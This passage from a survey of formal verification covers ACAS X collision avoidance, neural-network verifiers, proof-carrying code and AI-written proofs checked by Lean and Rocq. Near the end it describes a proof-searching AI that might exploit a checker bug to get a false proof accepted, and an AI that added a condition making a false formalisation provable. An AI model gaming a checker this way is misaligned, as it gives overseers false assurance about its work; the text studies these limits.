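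Designers could build the safe regions into ACAS X as well as use them to find faults, and Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of doing this. Designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty in the optimisation, or add such a penalty during flight. They could also put a guard after the table to replace any advisory outside its safe region. A guard would give the strongest guarantee wherever the theorem's assumptions held, but it would add another component to the system.

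Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make any manoeuvre within set limits, even an unhelpful one. The limits are essential because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The researchers proved conditions under which the pilot receiving the advice always has some way to avoid a near collision, though that pilot must still choose the right acceleration.

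### The evidence that regulators accepted

According to Katz and colleagues, the case for ACAS X combined simulations, flight tests and review by committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, pilots and controllers. Others in the aviation community often evaluated the design independently, and the committees discussed those results too. Regulators did not require a proof that the table was safe in every situation.

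The simulations used an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close together. Researchers built it from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States. They generated encounters from the model and estimated the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Near collisions are so rare that ordinary sampling could take billions of runs, so the researchers could instead generate dangerous encounters more often and correct for this in the estimate. They also used a learning program to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

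The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, then went through two major rounds of flight tests, totaling 279 scripted encounters. Testers used them to check the simulations, collect pilots' opinions of the alerts and find faults. The encounters were too few, and too carefully arranged, to measure collision risk. In a later evaluation, crews flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

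Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the requirements, which include the logic as computer code, and the FAA issued a technical order for manufacturers. Approval for an aircraft type also depends on how the equipment works once installed. Monitoring continues in service, because both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory.

In earlier simulations, TCAS reduced the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one aircraft carried it, and about 62-fold when both did and their pilots responded. The developers of ACAS X were therefore trying to improve on a system that already worked well. According to Katz and colleagues, they dramatically reduced unwanted alerts, partly by studying where TCAS's rules conflicted with how controllers use the airspace. The effect on actual collisions is much harder to measure, because jet airliners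 now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours.

Regulations still required TCAS on large airliners when Katz and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. Aircraft with TCAS and aircraft with ACAS X will share airspace for years, so ACAS X uses the same coordination messages and, on airliners, the same set of advisories. Other versions of ACAS X are for drones and also give instructions to turn, because drones may climb too slowly to rely on vertical maneuvers.

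In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world. TCAS worked as intended, according to Katz and colleagues. The aircraft were well below 1,000 feet, where TCAS gives no resolution advisories. ACAS Xr, a further version of ACAS X, will extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

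## Neural networks for collision avoidance: what has been proved about them

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its advice on turns comes from a table that a computer optimised in much the same way as the table for airliners. Researchers trained small neural networks to imitate the table. These prototypes became a standard test case for proving properties of trained models, partly because the table shows what each network is supposed to do, and few trained models have a comparable reference.

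### Fitting the table into an aircraft

The table covers seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), two angles, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of values, it scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The optimisation produced a table of scores hundreds of gigabytes in size. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly, but it was still over 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for a version that would run on existing ones. They estimated that a version under 120 MB would be small enough.

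Their first network needed only 2.4 MB. Its preferred advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million. The network also took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The researchers therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times to loss of vertical separation. Only one had to run at a time, so the system was slightly faster than the table.

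They then compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Advisory reverses direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Alert stops and starts again | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The first 45 networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that made the table's scores jump sharply, which small networks reproduce badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back in flight. They also changed the training to allow for the other penalties that ACAS Xu adds in flight. The final networks were about as safe as the table in simulation, though they reversed their advice more often.

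The compression also made faults harder to repair. An engineer can correct a bad entry in a table without affecting the others, but changing one weight in a network can alter the advice across almost the whole range of inputs. When the researchers deleted the least important connections, errors appeared throughout that range. Engineers therefore have to recheck the whole system after any change, as they do with TCAS.

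### Splitting a network into linear cases

The networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it outputs 0:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. To prove a property, a *verifier* checks each on-off combination for an input that breaks it. If there is none, the property holds for every input.

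Take a made-up network with one input, the distance x to the intruder in thousands of feet, and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(5 − 2x)

The score for "clear of conflict" is y = h₁ + h₂, and the score for turning is always 1.8. The network chooses the option with the lower score. To prove that it never reports "clear" when the intruder is within 4,000 feet, the verifier searches for a counterexample, which would be a distance x between 0 and 4 (in thousands of feet) with y < 1.8.

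| h₁ | h₂ | Range of x | Score y | When is y < 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 5 − 2x | Only if x > 1.6, so never in this range |
| On | On | 1 to 2.5 | 4 − x | x > 2.2 |
| On | Off | 2.5 to 4 | x − 1 | x < 2.8 |
| Off | Off | None | 0 | The case cannot occur |

The property is false, because the network outputs "clear" between 2,200 and 2,800 feet. An engineer who tested the network at each multiple of 1,000 feet would have found scores of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 3 and seen nothing wrong. If the score for turning were 1.2 instead, no case would contain a violation, and the verifier would prove the property for every distance in the range.

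Each unit can be on or off, so two units give four cases and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases by calculating limits on each unit's input. For example, if x is between 3 and 4, h₁ must be on and h₂ must be off, so only one case remains.

### Reluplex and the ten properties

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Earlier verifiers that made no simplifying assumptions could handle only 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle the full networks.

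Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear conditions. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and temporarily allows values that do not match. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit have failed. The researchers found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others.

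They tested ten properties. The times in the table are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
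| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | False | 11 |
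| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The properties are narrower than these short descriptions suggest. Property 3, for example, covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second.

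For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on far more networks, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues reported that this was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That may be reasonable, but it means the specification was wrong for 35 of the 36 networks, and people noticed only after a proof had failed.

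The same paper proved that deciding whether any input can break such a property is *NP-complete*. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can calculate this for each of n conditions and add up the results. The total can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies every condition at once. A fast method for checking all networks would therefore also solve all puzzles of this kind, and with them thousands of other problems for which nobody expects a fast method. Unless P = NP, no verifier can handle every network in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. This concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier.

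### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools.

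The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. The competition uses the same ten properties and applies the first four to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved all of them, with less than two minutes allowed per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the problems was property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time.

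The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Each property requires that the label of one photograph stay the same when certain pixels change slightly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16, and some newer models have about a trillion. The competition also included two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, each with fewer than 80,000 weights.

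The tools can fail even on networks much smaller than VGG-16. One set of 60 problems used image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The organisers deliberately included hard cases, and the best tool solved 38.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second overall, gave none, although its developers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That record is encouraging but not conclusive, because the judges normally learn that a claimed proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. Some problems are therefore designed to have counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss.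 Ladner and colleagues want every tool eventually to produce a proof that others can check.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single decision. Property 3 requires only that the network not report "clear", so a network could satisfy it by advising a turn towards the intruder. Even a sensible first turn does not guarantee safety, because the network gives new advice every second and might reverse it.

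To cover a whole encounter, a verifier has to analyse the network together with the movement of the aircraft. Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, did this for five of the networks. They began at the moment when the drone detects the intruder and divided the possible starting positions and directions into 198,764 small cells. For each cell, a program repeated three steps:

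1. Calculate a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach before the next advisory.
2. Find every advisory that the network might give for any point in that region.
3. Follow each of those advisories separately.

A cell is safe if, in every branch, the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other and the intruder ends up out of range. When the program could not prove this, it split the cell and tried again, because smaller cells give more precise results.

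The program proved safety for 90.3% of the starting region. The other 9.7% may also be safe, because the calculated regions include positions that the aircraft could never reach. In the most critical encounters, the intruder approached from the left. The model assumed that both aircraft stayed at the same height and kept a constant speed, that the intruder flew straight, and that the drone turned exactly as instructed, so an intruder that turned would need a new analysis.

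An invariant can extend the proof to encounters of any length. In one set of competition problems, a second network marks states of a system as safe. The verifier has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule, and that every step from a marked state leads to a marked state. Hoare's proof of his division program uses an invariant in the same way. Three tools solved all 12 of these competition problems in 2026, proving six and refuting six. The systems had only two to six variables.

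### Rounding errors and missing definitions

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network, and if two advisories have almost equal scores, the computers may select different ones.

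Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic. It checked how much error had built up and corrected it, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. The competition's judges now test each counterexample with one fixed version of the software, which makes their verdicts repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases could still give different results elsewhere. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stronger result than they need. For example, if they prove that the right advisory always wins by at least 0.01, and that rounding can never change the difference between scores by more than 0.001, the right advisory will also win on the real computer.

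A margin helps only if someone can write down the property to be proved. A few inequalities can define "straight ahead and approaching" because an intruder's distance and direction are numbers, but nobody has a formula for all the images that show a stop sign. Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. For a given image x and a small number δ, they prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ in which each pixel is within δ of the corresponding pixel in x. This doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

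Some competition problems use one network to help specify another. For example, one network might generate pictures of a car at a stated distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The proof then covers a much wider range of pictures, but only those the first network can generate, so it doesn't cover fog if that network never generates a car in fog.

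### Keeping the table, or adding a guard

One hybrid design uses the network only where it has been verified. It divides the inputs into cells and uses a verifier to find the cells in which the network always gives acceptable advice, judged against the original table. In flight, a simple program finds the current cell and uses the network if the verifier has approved it there. Otherwise, the program uses a stored piece of the table.

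This works only if most cells pass. The networks take up 2.4 MB of the 120 MB limit, which leaves room for just under 6% of a 2 GB table. The hybrid also keeps any mistakes in the table, such as the kind Jeannin and colleagues found in ACAS X, because the verifier checks only that the network's output matches the table.

The *Simplex architecture*, which is unrelated to the simplex algorithm, doesn't require proof about the network. A complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches. If the system comes too close to danger, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built such a backup for ACAS X in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. Their proof holds whichever permitted actions the main controller chooses before the next check, much as the seL4 proof holds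 even if programs behave maliciously.

The monitor has to work out which of four regions the aircraft are in.

| Region | Meaning | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safeable | A safe plan will still be available at the next check | Leaves the main controller in charge |
| Critical | A safe plan is available now but may be gone by the next check | Starts the safe plan |
| Unsafe | No plan can guarantee safety, though the aircraft may still miss each other | Chooses the plan that comes closest to being safe |
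| Fail | A violation has happened or is unavoidable | Cannot prevent it |

The monitor must therefore detect danger while there is still time for the backup to work. In the earlier example of two aircraft flying straight at each other, an immediate climb was safe if it began when they were at least about 6,050 feet apart. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the pilot takes five seconds to respond. The aircraft close another 6,000 feet in those six seconds, so the monitor has to act by about 12,050 feet even if both stay level. If the main controller might order a descent in the meantime, the monitor has to act earlier still. To keep the guarantee with longer delays, the monitor must interrupt more encounters that would have ended safely.

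The monitor also needs accurate positions and speeds, and it must detect when the intruder manoeuvres more sharply than the proof assumed. If it uses the same faulty sensor as the network, both may miss the danger. It also needs a precise definition of danger, so it cannot check properties that nobody can write down.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Claviere and colleagues describe a typical aviation safety requirement as a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour of flight. By the rule used earlier for 3,000 runs, supporting that figure with tests alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. The world's jet airliners fly a little over 75 million hours a year, according to the 2025 review by Sydney Katz and colleagues, so the whole fleet would have to fly for about 40 years to complete the tests.

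Aviation standards therefore also govern how engineers develop a system. Engineers must break the system's requirements down into a complete specification for each part, then show that each part meets its specification. Claviere and colleagues argue that this process does not work for neural networks. Training examples specify what the network should do only at individual points, and training does not guarantee that the resulting network is correct. They analysed whole encounters so that they could state the requirement for the aircraft instead of the network.

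Regulators have begun to adapt their methods. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can examine a learned system before approval, as they would other software, but a learning system also needs continuing checks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the developers managed the data and training properly and that the model works on inputs it was not trained on.

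EASA has also studied formal proof as part of that evidence, in a 2023 report with Collins Aerospace. In 2022 Collins had given VNN-COMP a realistic example, a set of networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last, which airlines could use to schedule maintenance. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 and refuting 17. Two of the three kinds of property apply only near particular recorded inputs, so even proving every property would leave most possible sensor readings unchecked.

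## Proof-carrying code and proofs written by AI

The organisers of the neural-network competition want verifiers to produce proofs that anyone can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University worked out such a scheme for machine code. They wanted to let an application install a small program of its own inside an operating system's kernel, where code runs fast. The usual protection against errors was to check operations while the code ran, which slowed it down.

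With *proof-carrying code*, all the checking happens once, before the program starts:

1. The kernel's designers publish a *safety policy*, which defines what installed code may do and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The producer of the code proves that it obeys the policy.
3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof together.
4. A checker in the kernel calculates, from the code it has received, the statement that needs a proof. It then checks that the enclosed proof establishes exactly that statement.
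5. If so, the kernel runs the code at full speed with no further checks. If not, it rejects the code.

Because of step 4, tampering is either detectable or harmless. If someone alters the code in transit, the checker normally calculates a different statement, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the old proof is still valid, the altered code also obeys the policy.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, and they thought any programmer who distrusted it could easily write their own.

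### The condition for one memory access

In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each process. Each entry is an eight-byte tag followed by an eight-byte data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel calls the installed code with the address of the tag in register r0, so the data word is at r0 + 8.

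The installed program adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it. Only one of its seven instructions writes to memory. The table shows what must be true before each instruction for that write to be safe. The checker calculates these conditions from the bottom up, so the table is easiest to read in that order.

| | Instruction | Condition for a safe write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | If the word at (r0 + 8) − 8 is not 0, r0 + 8 is writable |
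| 2 | r0 := word at r0 + 8 | If the word at r1 − 8 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 3 | r2 := word at r1 − 8 | If the word at r1 − 8 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 5 | If r2 = 0, go to 7 | If r2 is not 0, r1 is writable |
| 6 | Write r0 to address r1 | r1 is writable |
| 7 | Return | None |

Whenever an instruction gives a register a new value, the checker substitutes that value into the condition below, as Dijkstra replaced n with n − 1 to find the guard for his buffer. The result in the top row is the *verification condition* for the write. The kernel guarantees that r0 + 8 is writable if the word at r0 is not 0, so the producer only has to prove that (r0 + 8) − 8 equals r0. Because sums in a 64-bit register can wrap round, this proof assumes that r0 starts with a valid 64-bit value, which the policy guarantees.

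The two instructions that read memory add similar conditions. The checker took 1.4 milliseconds to validate the whole proof. If the programmer had left out instruction 5, the condition would have been that r0 + 8 is always writable. The kernel doesn't guarantee that, so no proof would have existed.

### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on *packet filters*, short routines that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether an application should receive it. They wrote four in hand-tuned assembly language. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes.

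| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee generated them in five to ten seconds with a theorem prover they admitted was a toy, although at first a programmer sometimes had to add facts about arithmetic to it.

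They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The filters were about ten times as fast as equivalents for the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets and checks each instruction as the filter runs. The filters were also about 25% faster than code with extra checking instructions inserted, even though that code had a looser rule about which memory it could read. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Every packet is at least 64 bytes long, but the programmers could not express this in Modula-3, so the compiler kept checks that the proofs made unnecessary.

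Checking the proof takes longer than the preparation the other methods need, so a filter has to run for a while to make up the time. The TCP filter overtook the Berkeley version after 1,200 packets, or about one second on that network, and the version with inserted checks after 28,000 packets, or about half a minute.

### A producer that nobody has to trust

A digital signature shows who signed a program, but the program may still be unsafe. A proof shows that the code obeys the policy, no matter who wrote it or how. The producer could be an attacker, or a program that tries instructions more or less at random.

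A *superoptimiser* is close to that second kind of producer. It takes a short piece of machine code and searches for a faster piece that does the same job, sometimes trying millions of candidates. It can quickly discard most of them by running them on a few test inputs. An *equivalence checker* then tries to prove that a surviving candidate gives the same result as the original on every input.

Suppose the original code divides x by 8 and keeps the remainder. Division is slow, and the search finds a much faster candidate, x AND 7, which keeps the last three binary digits of x. The two agree in every test with x from 0 to 1,000. The equivalence checker finds that they differ at x = −3, where the remainder in C is −3 but x AND 7 is 5. The superoptimiser has to reject the candidate unless the surrounding code guarantees that x is never negative.

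A search can therefore produce a design that has a proof, as long as there is an exact statement of what the design must do. Thompson had no such statement for his tone-detecting circuit, and no theory that covered how it worked. A superoptimiser uses the original code as its specification, so it also preserves the original's mistakes. The equivalence checker becomes part of the trusted base too, unless it produces a proof that a simpler checker can verify.

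### Loop invariants and the Linux verifier

The four packet filters had no loops. For code with loops, the producer has to supply an invariant for each loop, as Hoare did for his division program. Necula and Lee tried this with a 39-instruction routine that calculates a checksum for packet headers. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But their prover could not find the loop invariant, so they wrote it by hand. They called this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

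Proofs can also grow exponentially when a program has many conditional statements in a row, the problem that worried Dijkstra. Extra invariants between the statements can split such a proof into short pieces, but again someone has to find them. A producer can insert a run-time check where the proof is difficult, although this slows the program somewhat.

The safety policy must also be a formula. Necula and Lee could express rules about memory and expected to be able to express others, such as a rule that a program must release a lock before a later step. Their policy did not require a packet filter to be useful, so a filter that rejected every packet would satisfy it.

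Few systems adopted the scheme directly, mainly because the alternatives spared programmers from producing proofs. Java, which was new in 1996, checked the types in a simplified machine language before running a program and checked array accesses while it ran. These checks couldn't enforce a rule as specific as the one about tags, but they needed almost no extra work from the programmer.

Linux lets users run code in its kernel through eBPF, a successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter. The producer sends only a program, and a *verifier* inside the kernel analyzes it by following the possible routes through it and calculating the range of values that each register can hold. If the program computes i AND 255, for example, the result must lie between 0 and 255, so the verifier lets the program use it as a position in a 256-byte table. The verifier rejects any program that it cannot show to be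 safe, including some that are safe. The kernel can then translate an accepted program into machine code, which avoids the slow interpretation of the older filters.

The drawback is a much larger trusted base, because the kernel contains a complicated analysis program instead of a few pages of proof checker. If that program miscalculates a range of values, it can accept code that writes outside the code's own memory. Security researchers have used such errors to take control of the kernel.

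### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Machine-code proofs stayed rare for large programs because people had to find the invariants and proofs themselves. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a partnership with Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification. Earlier that year, Theorem had used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a verification textbook from one proof language to another. Theorem estimated that the translation took two person-days of human work instead of 2.75 person-years.

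Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, so the two companies derived their specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service *fuzzes* open-source software, which means it runs the software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that receives a string of bytes and passes it to part of the library. The programmer who writes the entry point expects the program to exit normally whatever the bytes are. This expectation becomes a theorem when it is stated for every possible string of bytes.

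EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the claim that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed *assertion* (a check that programmers insert to confirm something they believe is true). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a widely used proof assistant, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

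The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. These libraries contain many loops, so Claude also had to find invariants of the kind Necula and Lee had written by hand. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but its theorem is much stronger because it covers everything the kernel's functions do, not just whether they crash.

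An attempt to prove a false statement can reveal why it is false. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit length from a file, adds 8 for a header and reserves that many bytes of memory. If the length is 4,294,967,290, the sum wraps round to 2. The program reserves two bytes and copies the rest of the file into them, overwriting the memory that follows. Only eight of the 4.3 billion possible lengths cause this, so a tester who picked lengths at random would need more than 500 million attempts on average to find one. Someone trying to prove that the copy always fits would get stuck at once, because they would have to show that the sum never wraps, and nothing in the program ensures that.

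Real fuzzers do better than random choice because they try extreme values and build on inputs that reach new parts of the code. Even so, OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. In libexpat, a library that reads XML files, for example, certain inputs could overflow a buffer.

A failed proof attempt doesn't always mean the code has a bug, because the prover may have missed a valid proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing its specifications for the targets Claude could not prove, and the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Anthropic is also releasing parts of the trusted base and has invited others to check the work.

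The theorems apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most computers that use these libraries have x86 or Arm processors, for which compilers produce different machine code. The proofs also leave out functions that the tests never call, code that a program loads while running, and faulty hardware.

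A program that doesn't crash can also give wrong answers. An XML reader that silently dropped every second word could pass a test that checks only for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such errors, which break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Its researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

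### Proofs that nobody reads

In the OSS-Fuzz project, people had written the libraries years earlier with no proof in mind, and a search supplied the arguments afterwards. Dijkstra had warned against writing a program first and proving it later. A language model that writes proofs until a checker accepts one fits Newell and Simon's description of a generator and a test. Unlike the measurements of an evolved antenna, the checker's test covers every input in the theorem, provided that the checker is sound.

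In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) called proof writing one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handcrafted code without one.

People cannot realistically read the resulting proofs. Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic describes as 13 million lines with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone reading one line a second without stopping would need about five months to finish it. A contributor to zkSecurity's research notes with about ten years of experience in program verification suspects that reading such proofs is becoming an obsolete skill.

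As with seL4, the answer to De Millo and colleagues is to trust the checker instead, but checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, the proof assistant that checked Claude's proof. The security firm exploited the bug to make Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

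Such bugs matter more when a program searches for proofs. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on one without noticing, but a program that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might find the bug before a real proof. If the statement is false, exploiting the bug is the only way to succeed. This would be the same kind of failure as a circuit that scores well because of quirks in the measurement.

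The best protection is a second checker. When two independently written kernels (the small core programs that check each step) disagree, they expose errors that neither would reveal alone (Lean developers, 2026). A false proof would then be accepted only if each kernel had a bug that let it through. Running a second checker takes far less work than having people read millions of lines, and is probably more reliable, since Dijkstra and four colleagues all believed a wrong proof that was short enough to read.

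Engineers can still learn more from reading a proof than from a checker's verdict. When the seL4 team added a feature that broke several invariants, it knew which parts of the design depended on them. Engineers who know only that a checker accepted the proof know that the program satisfies the theorem, but not which features of the program they must preserve when they change it. They can ask the AI for a new proof after every change, but they may learn only then that none exists.

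### Checking the specification and the machine model

Ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems, quoted on kirancodes.me, concerns compressing data and then decompressing the result. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, presented the program as verified from end to end. A tester then used Claude to attack it. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, according to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs. The other was a denial-of-service bug, which lets an attacker make a program unusable.

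Those bugs were in code that nobody had verified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, worry more about proofs that prove the wrong thing. They point out that a checker cannot determine whether a formal model matches the real program, or whether the theorem expresses what people want. If an AI writes the model, the theorem and the proof, and nobody reviews the model and the theorem, errors in them can go unnoticed.

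In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

A theorem can go wrong more subtly. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI system that had to formalise the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic "if P, then Q" is true when P is impossible, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean,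 but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that a claim that software is verified is harder to check than a bug report. Anyone can check a bug report by running the program and watching it fail. Checking a claim of verification requires examining the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the claim. Keles suggests that people trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because the researchers' reputations were at stake and other experts had examined the work closely. By Keles's rough guess, AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and expert scrutiny cannot keep pace. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

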